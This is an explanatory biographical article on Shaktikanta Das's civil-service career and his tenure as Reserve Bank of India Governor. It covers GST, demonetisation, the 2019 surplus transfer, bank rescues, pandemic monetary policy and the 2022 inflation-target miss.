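# Shaktikanta Das: career from Indian Administrative Service officer to Reserve Bank of India Governor

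## How did Das rise from Tamil Nadu's civil service to the top of the finance ministry?

Shaktikanta Das (born 26 February 1957) is a retired Indian civil servant. He led the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, from December 2018 to December 2024, and has worked in the Prime Minister's Office since February 2025. Before leading the RBI, he spent 37 years in the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the civil service whose officers fill the top posts in state and national government, finishing as Economic Affairs Secretary in the finance ministry. He became a public figure in that job in November 2016, as the official who explained why the government had just cancelled most of the country's cash.

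Officers enter the IAS through a national examination. The government then assigns each of them to a cadre, the state where the officer will serve until retirement, apart from spells in Delhi. Young officers start in the districts and soon take charge of one as district collector (or district magistrate). The collector is responsible for land revenue, public order, disaster relief and much else in an area that often has more than a million inhabitants. Officers then move to departments in the state capital. Those who go to Delhi rise from joint secretary to additional secretary to secretary, the civil servant who runs a department under a minister. Officers mostly stay when elections bring in new ministers, and Das rose in the finance ministry under the Congress party and then under its rival, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

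### Tamil Nadu

Das comes from the eastern state of Odisha. He earned bachelor's and master's degrees in history at St Stephen's College, Delhi, and a postgraduate degree in public administration at the University of Birmingham, according to Business Standard's *Who is Shaktikanta Das*. In 1980 he joined the IAS in the cadre of Tamil Nadu, a large industrial state in the south, where he learned Tamil.

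His state career followed the usual pattern. According to a December 2018 profile in The Wire, he started as district magistrate of Dindigul and of Kancheepuram and went on to senior posts in commercial taxes, revenue and industries. In commercial taxes, he oversaw the sales taxes that state governments depend on, which he would later ask the states to give up. His admirers usually mention that in industries he carried out the state's policy on special economic zones, which are areas with lighter tax and customs rules for exporters, and quickly allotted government land to private technology companies when neighbouring Karnataka was well ahead in attracting them.

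Years later, Das also faced accusations over land. In June 2016 Subramanian Swamy, a BJP politician, alluded to a pending case over claims that Das, as industries secretary, had helped the Congress politician P. Chidambaram obtain property in the coastal town of Mahabalipuram. A month later the website PGurus alleged that an American manufacturer, Sanmina-SCI, had got 100 acres of state land too cheaply under Das. Finance minister Arun Jaitley, also of the BJP, publicly defended Das against Swamy, according to NDTV's *New RBI Governor Das* (2018), and the finance ministry called the PGurus story false. The Wire described the accusations as unproven and gave them no credence.

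### Budgets under two governments

Das joined the finance ministry as a joint secretary in 2008, when Chidambaram was minister, and stayed when Pranab Mukherjee took over. He worked on the Union Budget, the national government's annual plan of taxes and spending, for five years in a row, first as joint secretary and then as additional secretary. By the time he retired, he had worked on eight budgets, according to the Reserve Bank of India's notice *Shri Shaktikanta Das appointed as Governor of RBI* (2018).

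Das spent more than five years in the central government under Congress ministers, and the Congress-led government first made him a secretary, in charge of the Department of Fertilizers, on 26 December 2013. The government's notice of his 2015 promotion, which appeared as Business Standard's *Shaktikanta Das Takes over as Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs* (2015), also lists earlier service in that department as Joint Secretary (Budget) and Additional Secretary. Mahapatra (2025), in *Das Tasked To Sherpa PMO, Tackle India's Formidable Economic Challenges*, mistakenly dates his move to Delhi to 2014, after the BJP won power. The error matters a little because it makes the Modi government seem responsible for his rise.

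He stayed there less than six months. Narendra Modi became prime minister on 26 May 2014, and on 14 June the new government named Das Revenue Secretary in place of Rajiv Takru, who had held the post only since March. Business Standard's *Govt appoints Shaktikanta Das as Revenue Secy* (2014) noted that this was the government's first high-level change in the finance ministry. Mathew (2018), in *Shaktikanta Das, PM Modi's Man Friday*, writes that the government chose Das because it needed someone who already knew how to put a budget together. The budget was due within weeks, and it was ready 25 days after he started.

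### The goods and services tax

The Revenue Secretary runs the department in charge of national taxes. In 2014 its largest unfinished project was the goods and services tax (GST), which governments of both parties had debated for years.

India's constitution divided the power to tax between the centre and the states. The centre taxed services, and it taxed goods as they left the factory. The states taxed goods when they were sold or, in many cases, brought in from elsewhere. A business generally could not deduct the tax it had paid to one government from what it owed the other, so buyers ended up paying tax on tax. GST replaced nearly a dozen central and state levies with a single tax. Each seller charges it on the sale price and deducts the GST already paid on supplies, so in effect each stage of production pays only on the value it adds. The main difficulty was political because every state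 had to give up taxes it controlled and could raise at will.

Das played a real part in introducing the goods and services tax, but it is easy to overstate. Business Standard's *Shaktikanta Das*, a news agency profile from December 2024, calls him instrumental in coordinating with the states and the key man behind both the planning and the rollout. The dates suggest a smaller role. He left the revenue department at the end of August 2015, and Hasmukh Adhia ran it for the 22 months before the tax took effect on 1 July 2017, a month after Das retired. Mathew credits Das with overseeing the preparatory work behind the final law, and NDTV credits him with building consensus before the rollout. Those accounts seem about right, though neither names a clause he wrote or a state he persuaded. In public he promoted the tax confidently, and The Asian Age's *Shaktikanta Das* reports his prediction that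 it would help the economy grow by 8 per cent.

### Economic Affairs Secretary

On 31 August 2015 Das moved within the ministry to the Department of Economic Affairs, which prepares the budget, oversees capital markets and arranges the government's borrowing with the RBI. He was known there for insisting on holding down the deficit, and reportedly pressed Jaitley to keep to his targets when others in government wavered. When Amazon listed products decorated with the Indian flag, Das told the company on Twitter that it had "better behave".

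The job also gave him a seat on the RBI's central board as the government's nominee. He attended the board's July 2016 meeting in Bengaluru in that capacity, according to the RBI. Four months later, he was involved in the most disputed economic decision of Modi's first term both as a government official and as a member of the RBI's board.

### Demonetisation: the decision

At 8 p.m. on 8 November 2016, Modi announced on television that 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. BloombergQuint put these notes at 86 per cent of the currency in circulation. Indians call the measure demonetisation.

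Under section 26(2) of the Reserve Bank of India Act, the government may withdraw "any series" of notes "on recommendation of" the RBI's central board. In this case the government acted first, writing to the RBI on 7 November. The board met at 5 p.m. the next day, and its recommendation reached the government in time for Modi's broadcast. This timeline comes from the petitioners' case in the Supreme Court of India's *Vivek Narayan Sharma versus Union of India* (2023), argued by their lead counsel, P. Chidambaram, who was Das's first finance minister. Chidambaram also pointed out that seven of the board's seats for outside directors were vacant when it met, and that only three independent directors remained.

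The minutes of the meeting became public in 2019, after Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency campaigner, had pursued the RBI for 28 months. They record Das as present, along with the then Governor, Urjit Patel, as Madhyamam's *RBI warned of demonetisation impact on Indian economy* reported. They also show the directors disputing much of the finance ministry's reasoning before they approved its plan. Nayak (2019), in *CIC threat compels RBI to share minutes that rubber-stamped DeMon exercise*, went through the points of disagreement:

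- The ministry argued that the stock of 500 rupee notes had grown by 76 per cent between 2011 and 2016, and that of 1,000 rupee notes by 109 per cent, while the economy had grown by only 30 per cent. The directors replied that the last figure was net of inflation and the first two were not, and that the gap was unremarkable once one corrected for this.
- The ministry wanted to destroy black money, meaning income hidden from the tax authorities. The directors thought that people held most of it in gold and property, which the measure would not touch.
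- The ministry cited an estimated 4 billion rupees of counterfeit notes. The directors considered this insignificant beside the total in circulation.

They expected a short-term loss of output as well. Yet the board called the measure "commendable", and Nayak found no argument for that verdict in the minutes beyond brief references to financial inclusion and electronic payments. He concluded that the board had rubber-stamped a decision made elsewhere. The government answered that the minutes captured only the last step and that the two institutions had been consulting for six months. The minutes partly support this, since they mention an unnamed deputy governor who had worked with the government on the plan for that long. Nayak inferred from the wording that the rest of the board had known nothing about it.

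Das's own share in the plan is harder to establish. The Wire places him among the few officials who knew in advance, and the 2024 agency profile describes him as the central figure in the planning. The sources also disagree about who drafted the implementation scheme. Nayak, working from the minutes, writes that the ministry drew up a draft and sent it to the RBI. According to The Wire, however, the government's affidavit to the Supreme Court said that the RBI proposed the draft scheme along with its recommendation. If Nayak is right, Das's ministry did the work, perhaps under him. His role after the announcement is much better documented.

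### Demonetisation: the changing rules

Under the first rules, people could exchange up to 4,000 rupees in old notes for new ones at a bank until 30 December, and the government promised to review that limit after 15 days. They could deposit any amount of old notes in a bank account if the bank had verified the holder's identity, and up to 50,000 rupees if it had not. For the first three days, people could still spend old notes at government hospitals, pharmacies, railway booking counters, milk booths and petrol stations.

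The government then extended and widened the list of places that could take old notes in a series of notifications. On 25 November it ended the exchange of old notes, five weeks earlier than first announced. From then until 15 December, the exempted outlets could accept only the old 500 rupee note. On 2 December the government abruptly removed petrol stations and airport ticket counters from the list because, Firstpost reported, people were using them to launder old notes. An ordinance of 30 December ended the RBI's liability for the cancelled notes. After that, only limited groups could still hand them in, chiefly Indians who had been abroad during the exchange period. Residents among them had until 31 March 2017 and non-residents until 30 June.

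Das had to explain all this. He took questions on the day of the announcement and appeared regularly at the government's press conferences in the weeks that followed, while Patel said very little. When a reporter asked about the Governor's silence, Das replied, "I am speaking on behalf of the government", and added that it was irrelevant who did the talking. His answer did not address the underlying question of whether the central bank had any part in a decision about the currency. Das also led the effort to print and distribute enough new 500 and 2,000 rupee notes to replace the old ones. BloombergQuint found in the minutes that the RBI's directors had received assurances on readiness before they voted. The weeks of queues suggest that those assurances were too optimistic.

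Opinion on his performance has been divided since early on. Mahapatra, who generally admires Das, reports that politicians and policymakers sharply criticised his handling as ad hoc and ill-informed, but that it still won him the prime minister's confidence. Open's *Shaktikanta Das*, a sympathetic profile from the first months of the pandemic, argues that people who laughed at the stream of clarifications did not consider the size of the administrative task. This defence has some merit. No official could have foreseen every way of dodging the rules, and some of the changes closed loopholes as people found them. But secrecy had kept the planning group small, and the public suffered from its oversights.

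### The case for and against, and the Supreme Court

In its notification, the government gave three reasons for the measure: fake notes were in wide circulation and hard to tell from real ones, people were storing undeclared wealth in high-value notes, and counterfeit money was funding terrorism and the drug trade. Ministers and the RBI's board also hoped to push the public towards electronic payment.

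Critics argued that the measure had harmed people. According to Nayak, more than a hundred people died while queuing at banks. In court, counsel for another petitioner cited a 2018 paper by Mahesh Vyas of the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private research firm, to argue that employment had fallen by 12 million compared with the two months before. Critics also doubted that the measure had worked. Nayak noted that by early 2019 electronic payments had grown many times over, but more cash was in circulation than on the day of the announcement.

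On 2 January 2023 a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court dismissed the challenges by four votes to one. Chidambaram had argued that "any series" of notes meant one particular series, and that cancelling every note of a denomination required an act of Parliament, as in 1946 and 1978. The majority rejected this argument and found no flaw in how the government had reached its decision, citing the six months of consultation. It answered the complaint about haste by saying that such a measure needs secrecy and speed, and that a leak would have defeated it. It also held the scheme proportionate to its stated aims and reasonably implemented, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to Union’s 2016 Demonetisation Scheme*.

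The majority declined to consider whether demonetisation had achieved those aims. It acknowledged that citizens had suffered hardship, but said that judges lack the expertise to assess the economic effects and that a government's errors of judgment, seen in hindsight, are not grounds for striking a measure down. The legal test was whether the decision had a reasonable connection with its purposes. A policy can pass that test and still do more harm than good, and the judgment did not resolve the doubts that the RBI's own directors had raised on that point in November 2016.

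### Retirement and two more posts

The government extended Das's service by three months, from 1 March to 31 May 2017, according to Business Standard's *DEA Secretary Shaktikanta Das gets 3-month extension*. His last budget, on 1 February that year, came four weeks earlier than usual and included the railway budget, which had previously been separate. New one rupee notes came out in his final month with his signature on them, because the finance ministry issues that note and the RBI issues all the others. The Wire reported that officials were already joking that he would one day sign the RBI's notes too.

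In November 2017 he took up two part-political, part-technical jobs, which he held until the government made him Governor of the RBI in December 2018. The first was membership of the Fifteenth Finance Commission. India appoints a finance commission roughly every five years to recommend how much central tax revenue should go to the states and how to divide it among them. This one was contentious from the start, and southern states such as Tamil Nadu feared they would lose revenue to the poorer and more populous north. Das knew both sides of the argument, having served a southern state for decades and the centre for nearly ten years. But he left before the commission reported, so none of its recommendations can safely be attributed to him.

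Das's work as India's sherpa to the G20, the group of major economies, is better documented. A sherpa represents a head of government in the negotiations before a summit, where officials settle most of the wording of the final communiqué. Modi wanted a paragraph in the communiqué on fugitive economic offenders, people who flee abroad to escape prosecution for financial crimes. The European Union took a different position, and Das had to persuade the other delegations that a seemingly trivial matter could undermine the global financial system. The paragraph was included, but Das later told Business Standard that "it required a lot of work from our side".

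## Why was a civil servant put in charge of the Reserve Bank, and how did he regulate lenders?

Das was still India's G20 sherpa when Urjit Patel resigned as Governor of the RBI on 10 December 2018. The next day, the government named Das to replace him. For months the finance ministry and the RBI had been fighting over how much of the RBI's capital should go to the government, how strictly to treat weak banks, and whether the RBI's board could overrule its Governor.

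### The quarrel of 2018

The RBI makes its profit largely from issuing money, since it pays no interest on banknotes and earns interest on the assets it holds against them. Each year it gives part of this profit to the government and keeps the rest to cover possible losses. It paid record sums in the three years before demonetisation, but the cost of printing new notes afterwards reduced the payment. By 2018 the government was short of money and a general election was due the following spring.

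According to Rediff's *Govt wanted Rs 3 lakh cr from RBI ahead of 2019 polls* (2023), Viral Acharya, the deputy governor in charge of monetary policy at the time, later wrote that people in the bureaucracy and the government wanted 2 to 3 trillion rupees ($30 billion to $40 billion) from provisions the RBI had built up under earlier governments. He called this a back-door way of having the central bank pay for the deficit. Acharya was a party to the dispute, but a news agency had reported in August 2018 that the government estimated the RBI's excess capital at an even larger 3.6 trillion rupees.

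The argument about weak banks was also partly about the election. The RBI had put 12 commercial banks under "prompt corrective action", a regime that restricts lending by banks with damaged balance sheets. In February 2018 it had issued stricter rules for handling troubled loans. The government wanted the lending restrictions eased and important power projects exempted from the new loan rules. Rai (2018), in *Heavy Government Hand Likely Forcing RBI Governor Out*, adds that ministers worried about credit to small businesses. Vinod Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India (the government's chief auditor), thought the government was the one overstepping.

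State-owned banks held about 70 per cent of the industry's assets, and the RBI had limited power over them. Unlike with private banks, it could not remove their directors, force them to merge or revoke their licences. Curbs on lending were among its few strong measures, which helps explain why Patel would not give them up.

The government used the RBI's board to influence the bank. Directors had traditionally advised the Governor and left decisions to him. In August 2018 the government appointed Swaminathan Gurumurthy, a Hindu nationalist journalist, to the board, and he and other directors friendly to the government began to press for changes in policy. Meetings that used to pass almost unnoticed became day-long battles, according to The Economist's *Urjit Patel, the head of the Reserve Bank of India, resigns*. A stronger board can be defended on the grounds that the elected government,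 rather than the Governor, answers for the economy, but some directors came from companies with an interest in the RBI's decisions.

The government also turned to Section 7 of the RBI Act, which no government had ever used. It allows the government to give the bank directions in the public interest after consulting the Governor. The Quint reports that the government wrote three letters under this section on 10 October, making more than a dozen demands. Rediff writes that the government only contemplated using the power. Both accounts can be true if the letters were the consultation required before a direction.

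On 26 October Acharya took the dispute public in a speech, *On the Importance of Independent Regulatory Institutions* (Acharya, 2018). He argued that governments think as far as the next election, while a central bank has to deal with the later consequences of cheap money and lax supervision. His main example was Argentina, where the central bank's chief resigned in 2010 after refusing to hand $6.6 billion of reserves to the treasury. Within a month, the yield on Argentine government bonds had risen by about 2.5 percentage points. Acharya thanked Patel for suggesting the theme, so he was hardly acting alone. Rai believes the government turned to Section 7 to retaliate for the speech. But if The Quint's date is right, the letters came first and the speech was more likely a reply to them.

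Acharya also listed ways a government can weaken a central bank without changing its formal status. The first was to appoint government officials instead of technocrats to posts such as Governor. Less than seven weeks later, the government appointed Das Governor.

### Patel leaves and Das arrives

A long board meeting on 19 November appeared to produce a truce. The board decided to set up an expert committee on how much capital the RBI needed, whose members the bank and the government would choose together. It also called for a review of the curbs on weak banks. Patel resigned on 10 December, four days before the next meeting was due and nine months before the end of his term. In *Statement by Governor*, Patel (2018) cited "personal reasons", thanked the bank's staff and directors, and did not mention the government. Rai suspects that Patel had learned who would sit on the committee and expected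 to lose, but concedes that the real reason will probably never be known.

Das took charge on 12 December for a three-year term. Civil servants had run the RBI before, and Das's supporters cited two with reputations for independence, Y. V. Reddy and D. Subbarao. The two Governors after Subbarao, Raghuram Rajan and Patel, were economists, and both had fallen out with the Modi government. One Mumbai economist told NDTV that after this experience a bureaucrat was "pretty much expected". Those conflicts probably explain most of the choice. Das had worked in the finance ministry and defended demonetisation in public. He had also said nothing about the disputes of 2018, as BloombergQuint's *Shaktikanta Das Is New RBI Governor* pointed out, so he could settle them without contradicting himself.

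Former RBI officials mostly welcomed him. S. S. Mundra, a former deputy governor, called him "a good and balanced choice" and blamed many of the recent troubles on poor communication, which Das was well placed to fix. C. Rangarajan, a former Governor, expected him to do well but hoped he would maintain the bank's independence once he joined it.

Firstpost's *MIT economist Abhijit Banerjee flays govt for appointing Das as RBI governor* (2018) reported that Banerjee, who would share a Nobel prize the following year, was alarmed by the appointment. He said that institutions exist partly to tie a government's hands, and that this was "too much untying". Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, made a narrower point that would probably be harder for the government to answer. Ministers had taken months to fill other senior posts but filled this one within 24 hours, so people would conclude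 that they had chosen Das first and then made Patel's position impossible. Sen gave no evidence that this had happened. He thought Das was capable and expected him to protect the RBI's independence, "but people are not going to believe it".

Subramanian Swamy, the BJP politician who had accused Das over land in 2016, made the crudest attack. Later that December he called the new Governor "highly corrupt" and said he had got Das removed from the finance ministry. The Week (2018) noted that he gave no details. The ministry had already answered the land allegation, which concerned a site for an American manufacturer. It said the Tamil Nadu cabinet had set the price and terms and the industries secretary merely issued the order, according to Business Standard's *FinMin defends DEA Secy Das in Chennai land deal* (2016). Swamy's claim about the removal does not fit the record either, since the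 government kept Das at the ministry for three months past his retirement date.

### The 2019 surplus transfer

Das faced his first real test in the dispute over reserves. The expert committee still had no members when he arrived. Bimal Jalan, a former Governor, led the committee, which reported in August 2019. The RBI's board adopted all its recommendations on 26 August.

The committee first separated realised equity, which the RBI has built up mainly from profits it kept, from revaluation balances, which are paper gains on gold, foreign currency and securities it has not sold. Some in the government had wanted to draw on these gains as well. The committee ruled this out because there is no cash behind them until the RBI sells the assets, so they could serve only as a cushion against falls in market prices. The committee sized this cushion using expected shortfall, the average loss in the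 worst cases. The target was enough to cover the average loss in the worst 0.5 per cent of cases, and the minimum was enough to cover the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent.

For realised equity, the committee recommended a buffer of between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent of the RBI's balance sheet. The rule for each year's payment follows from that range:

- If realised equity is above the required level, the government receives the whole of the year's net income.
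- If it is below 5.5 per cent, the RBI first uses its income to refill the buffer and pays out only what is left.
- If it is within the range, the board decides how much to set aside.

In June 2019 realised equity stood at 6.8 per cent. The board chose to let the buffer fall to 5.5 per cent, which released 526 billion rupees of old provisions. Keeping it at 6.5 per cent would have released 116 billion. With the year's income of 1.234 trillion rupees, the total transfer to the government came to 1.76 trillion, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Central Board accepts Bimal Jalan Committee recommendations and approves surplus transfer* (2019). Central Banking's *RBI hands over chunk of its capital to government* put the total at $24.7 billion. The RBI had already paid 280 billion rupees of it as an interim dividend.

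Rediff (2019) reported that Rahul Gandhi of the Congress party accused the government of "stealing" from the central bank. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called the criticism "outlandish" and replied that a committee of experts appointed by the RBI had devised the formula, according to Business Today's *RBI reserves transfer* (2019). Her defence holds for most of the money. About 70 per cent of it was that year's income, and the amount taken from old provisions was far below what Acharya said officials had wanted in 2018. But the formula did not require the board to choose the bottom of the range. The board, chaired by Das, did so, which gave the government about 410 billion rupees more.

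Anjan Basu, a former banker, focused on this choice in The Wire. He pointed out that the buffer had been 10.9 per cent of the balance sheet in 2009, and that the RBI was now halving it while requiring commercial banks to hold more capital than international rules demanded. He wrote that the committee had not envisaged a single large payment and had argued for unusual caution. Its report, quoted in Business Standard, described the RBI's provisions as the country's "savings for a rainy day". The Free Press Journal reported that Subbarao, one of the civil servants whose example had reassured people about Das, had warned before the payment that raiding a central bank's reserves shows a government's "desperation".

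Basu also predicted that the RBI would struggle to pay as much again soon. He was right at first. Figures given to the Parliament of India show that the next payment fell to 571 billion rupees, but the one after that rose to 991 billion, even though it covered an accounting period of only nine months. In 2024 the RBI paid 2.11 trillion, more than in 2019. The transfer therefore did no obvious lasting damage to the bank's ability to pay, though payments made in good years can't show whether a thinner buffer would have been enough in a severe crisis.

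On independence, I think the result was a compromise that favoured the government. The RBI kept its revaluation gains and got a written rule for future payments, which made it harder for ministers to demand whatever amount they chose. In return, the government immediately received the maximum the new rule allowed, in a weak year for the economy.

Das later explained his approach to Business Today, in a profile accompanying a lifetime achievement award from the magazine. He said differences between the ministry and the central bank are natural, but "best resolved through direct and internal discussions rather than through the media". Relations did improve. Deccan Herald wrote at the end of his term that communications had broken down so badly before him that the Prime Minister's Office sometimes had to step in. It also suggested that record dividends partly explained the improvement. The drawback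 of Das's approach is that outsiders cannot tell whether, or how often, the RBI refused a request.

### Non-bank lenders

Das also inherited a credit crisis. A few months before his appointment, Infrastructure Leasing & Financial Services (IL&FS), one of India's largest groups of non-bank lenders, had begun to default on its debts. Non-bank lenders often borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they depend on creditors to keep renewing their loans. After IL&FS defaulted, creditors became wary of the whole sector, and even sound companies had trouble raising cash.

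The government wanted the RBI to supply more money. In Patel's last week, Acharya had said the RBI was ready to act as lender of last resort to non-bank lenders, but conditions did not yet call for it. Das put more weight on restoring confidence. At one press conference he said the RBI would try to ensure that no non-bank lender of reasonable size failed. When his deputies told him afterwards that he had taken a risk, he agreed and said it was their job to protect him.

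This promise was risky for a regulator to make. It could calm creditors, but it could also encourage them to lend to badly run companies in the belief that the RBI would step in. In practice the RBI did not protect the people running those companies. In 2019 it superseded the board of Dewan Housing Finance Corporation, removing the directors from control, and it later did the same at SREI Infrastructure Finance and Reliance Capital. Large lenders did get into serious trouble, so the promise held only in the loose sense that the RBI tried to keep that trouble from spreading.

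Das's RBI first dealt with the crisis through emergency funding and requirements on how non-bank lenders managed their cash. In October 2021, it issued a longer-term framework that sorted these lenders into four layers (base, middle, upper and top) according to their size, their activities and the damage their failure could do to others. Small companies in the base layer face the lightest rules. Requirements on governance, disclosure and capital become stricter in the higher layers, and the RBI regulates the largest lenders almost like banks. Large lenders face stricter rules because their collapse can cut off credit to unrelated companies, as IL&FS had shown, while a small lender's collapse mainly hurts its own creditors.

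Mehul Pandya, who heads the credit-rating group CareEdge, told Business Today that Das had made the sector more stable while keeping credit flowing to people whom banks neglect. Pandya made these comments on the occasion of an award, so they were likely to be generous.

### Yes Bank and Lakshmi Vilas Bank

In 2020 the RBI had to rescue two private banks, the first of which was Yes Bank. The RBI began by imposing a moratorium, a temporary limit on what a bank can pay out. A moratorium stops a run and gives the authorities time to find new owners or new capital, but it also keeps depositors from their money.

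In the past, the authorities had usually arranged for a stronger bank to take over a failing one. Das wanted to avoid loading all of Yes Bank's problems onto one state-owned bank, so the RBI kept Yes Bank as a separate company and had it reconstructed with fresh capital from several investors. State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, led the group, which also included private banks and other financial institutions. Business Today describes this as a rescue with private capital, which is only partly true, since the government owns most of State Bank of India. The arrangement did spread the risk more widely than a forced merger would have.

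Lakshmi Vilas Bank was placed under a moratorium later that year, and this time the RBI chose a merger. Das says it approached all the Indian private banks as well as DBS, a Singaporean bank with a subsidiary in India. DBS was keen, and its parent had "deep pockets". The RBI let the subsidiary absorb Lakshmi Vilas Bank, although it had previously been reluctant to let a foreign bank acquire an Indian private one. The two cases suggest that Das had no fixed rule for failing banks and looked for whoever could supply the capital.

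Das's RBI also intervened before a bank reached that point. It appointed an additional director to the board of RBL Bank, another private lender, and took action against card networks and financial technology firms as well as banks. Deccan Herald judged that bad loans no longer endangered the financial system by the time he left, and credited the RBI's strict controls on the quality of banks' assets. Patel probably deserves some of that credit, because he defended tough rules for weak banks in 2018, when the government wanted them relaxed.

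### Digital money and a warning about AI

Das was more enthusiastic about payments. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts by phone, was already running when he became Governor, and by mid-2024 it was handling more than 14 billion transactions a month. The RBI also tested its own digital currency, the e-rupee, which is a direct claim on the central bank, as a banknote is. It tested one version for financial institutions and another for the public, starting the public pilot in December 2022. Users could pay with e-rupees through UPI's network, and the RBI tried out offline payments and money programmed for particular uses. Das said he wanted India to be "ready early". He also hoped that such currencies would make it cheaper to send money across borders, if countries could agree on common standards.

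He was more guarded about artificial intelligence. In *Central banking at crossroads*, a speech to a conference in New Delhi on 14 October 2024, Das (2024) said that AI and machine learning had opened new ways for financial institutions to do business and make profits. But he warned that if many banks rely on the same few technology companies, a failure at one could spread through the whole financial system. Wider use of AI also gives attackers more opportunities and makes data breaches more likely. Because the algorithms behind a decision are hard to audit or interpret, their effects on markets could be unpredictable.

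The first concern resembles the lesson of IL&FS, that trouble at one heavily connected company can spread to many others. Das left the remedy largely to the banks, saying they must put adequate safeguards in place. He said they should take advantage of AI and the big technology companies, and "not allow the latter to ride on them". He did not say which safeguards would be adequate, or how a supervisor should check a system whose decisions are hard to audit.

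## How did he handle the pandemic, inflation and the rupee?

As Governor, Das chaired the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the repo rate, the rate at which banks borrow from the RBI for short periods. The committee's target for consumer price inflation is 4 per cent, with a tolerance band from 2 to 6 per cent. Each of its six members has one vote, and the Governor gets a second only in a tie, according to the RBI's *Monetary Policy* page, so the other members could outvote him. But the committee does not control how much cash the RBI puts into the banking system or how many dollars it buys and sells, and several of Das's most disputed decisions were about cash and dollar operations.

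Das (2023), in *Art of Monetary Policy Making*, recalled that he was Economic Affairs Secretary when the government wrote inflation targeting into law in 2016. Growth was weak during his first year as Governor, and the Monetary Policy Committee lowered the repo rate from 6.5 to 5.15 per cent between February and October 2019.

### The emergency measures of 2020

When India locked down in March 2020, the committee brought its next meeting forward. On 27 March it cut the repo rate by 75 basis points to 4.4 per cent. All six members wanted a cut, but they split four to two on its size, according to the RBI's *Governor's Statement* (2020) of that day. On 22 May, again ahead of schedule, the committee cut the rate by another 40 basis points to 4 per cent, bringing the total reduction to 115 basis points in two months.

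A lower repo rate helps borrowers only if banks pass it on, and they had been slow to do so. According to the RBI's *Governor's Statement* (2020) of 22 May, the average rate on new loans had fallen by 114 basis points since February 2019. The repo rate had fallen by 210 basis points before the May cut, although banks had had little time to pass on the last 75.

Banks were also wary of lending. In March they were leaving about 3 trillion rupees a day with the RBI, which paid them interest at the reverse repo rate. The RBI cut that rate by more than it cut the repo rate, to 4 per cent in March and 3.35 per cent by late May, so that banks would earn less on idle money.

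The cheap long-term loans were meant to help companies. Investors were selling corporate bonds heavily, which made it expensive for companies to issue new ones. The RBI offered to lend banks up to 1 trillion rupees for as long as three years, at a rate tied to the repo rate, if they put the money into corporate bonds and similar debt. Banks could buy this debt from companies, or from mutual funds and non-bank lenders that needed cash. Only investment-grade debt qualified, so weaker firms got little direct help. Banks could also hold the bonds without marking them down when prices fell, which made them more willing to buy but hid some of the risk they were taking.

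The RBI also cut the cash reserve ratio, the share of deposits that banks must keep with the RBI, from 4 to 3 per cent. This released 1.37 trillion rupees and reached every bank, at a time when spare cash was very unevenly spread among them.

The pause on repayments helped borrowers most directly. Lenders could let customers skip three months of instalments, and in May the RBI extended the period to six months, ending on 31 August. A skipped instalment did not count as a default or damage the customer's credit record, but the customer still owed the money. A business that deferred interest on its working capital could turn the accumulated interest into a loan due by the following March. The pause also made it harder for banks and their supervisor to distinguish customers in temporary trouble from those who would never repay, because missed payments are the usual warning.

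Das put the cash support announced during the pandemic at 17.2 trillion rupees, or 8.7 per cent of GDP. The RBI also bought government bonds on a large scale to lower long-term interest rates. In *Central Banking in the 21st Century* (2024), a speech he gave in Kathmandu, he stressed that the RBI had not cut the repo rate below its 4 per cent inflation target and had preferred measures with fixed end dates.

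The first of those limits meant less than it seems. Banks had so much spare cash that few needed to borrow at the repo rate, and the overnight rate at which they lent to each other fell towards the reverse repo rate. The committee had voted for 4 per cent, but the effective rate was closer to the 3.35 per cent that the RBI had set on its own. Kumar, in *How RBI missed the inflation surge*, a Business Standard column, wrote that this made the committee "practically irrelevant". He accepted that the RBI had been right to supply cash in the first weeks, but made a good procedural case that the committee should have voted for lower rates if the economy needed them.

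### The missed target

Inflation had already been high in 2020. By Kumar's account, it averaged more than 6 per cent for over three quarters in a row, which the rules define as a failure to meet the target. But the lockdown had disrupted price collection in April and May, so the authorities treated those months as a gap in the data, and the RBI did not have to explain the high inflation. In March 2021 the government kept the inflation target unchanged for five more years, as the RBI had recommended. Later that year it gave Das a second three-year term.

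At the start of 2022, the RBI expected inflation to average 4.5 per cent in the financial year beginning that April. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, food and fuel prices jumped around the world, and Indian inflation reached 7.8 per cent in April. Pandey (2022), in *How RBI’s inflation targeting regime has had a stabilising influence*, gives the quarterly averages that decided the matter:

| Quarter of 2022 | Average inflation (per cent) | Upper limit (per cent) |
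| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 6.34 | 6 |
| April to June | 7.28 | 6 |
| July to September | 7.04 | 6 |

One quarter with inflation at 6 per cent or below would have restarted the count. All three were higher, so the RBI had to report to the government on why it had failed, what it would do, and how long it would need to return to the target. The report was due within a month of 12 October, when the September figure came out, and the committee met on 3 November to draft it.

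The day before that meeting, Das told a bankers' conference that writing the letter was "a fundamental element" of the system's transparency, according to The Hindu (2022). He also said he did not "have the privilege, the authority or the luxury" to publish it, as quoted in ThePrint's *RBI won’t immediately make letter on inflation response public, says Shaktikanta Das*. The government then told Parliament that the RBI Act did not allow publication, NDTV reported. Bloomberg (2022) instead wrote that the law did not require the government to publish the letter, and reported that the letter blamed global factors.

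Other countries handle this more openly. In Britain, the Governor of the Bank of England and the finance minister exchange public letters when inflation misses its target. Pandey counted five consecutive exchanges up to September 2022. Indians could not compare the promises in the RBI's letter with what happened afterwards.

### Was the RBI too slow?

Jayanth Varma, a finance professor and outside member of the RBI's monetary policy committee, had been voting against its low-rate stance since August 2021. In an early 2022 interview, published by ThePrint as *RBI credibility at risk, says lone dissenter on monetary policy panel*, he warned that waiting to raise rates might force the RBI to raise them further later. He was especially uncomfortable with promises about future policy, because the committee might need to change course quickly. The RBI's own projections allowed for inflation of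 7 per cent.

The committee kept the repo rate unchanged in April, then raised it by 40 basis points at an unscheduled meeting on 4 May. In Bloomberg's *Fed-Style Dot Plot Can Guide India Rates Well, Says Policy Hawk*, Varma blamed the delay on the RBI's February guidance. Kumar added that prices had been under pressure well before the war. He also objected that Das's RBI had openly put growth first, although the law makes price stability the primary objective.

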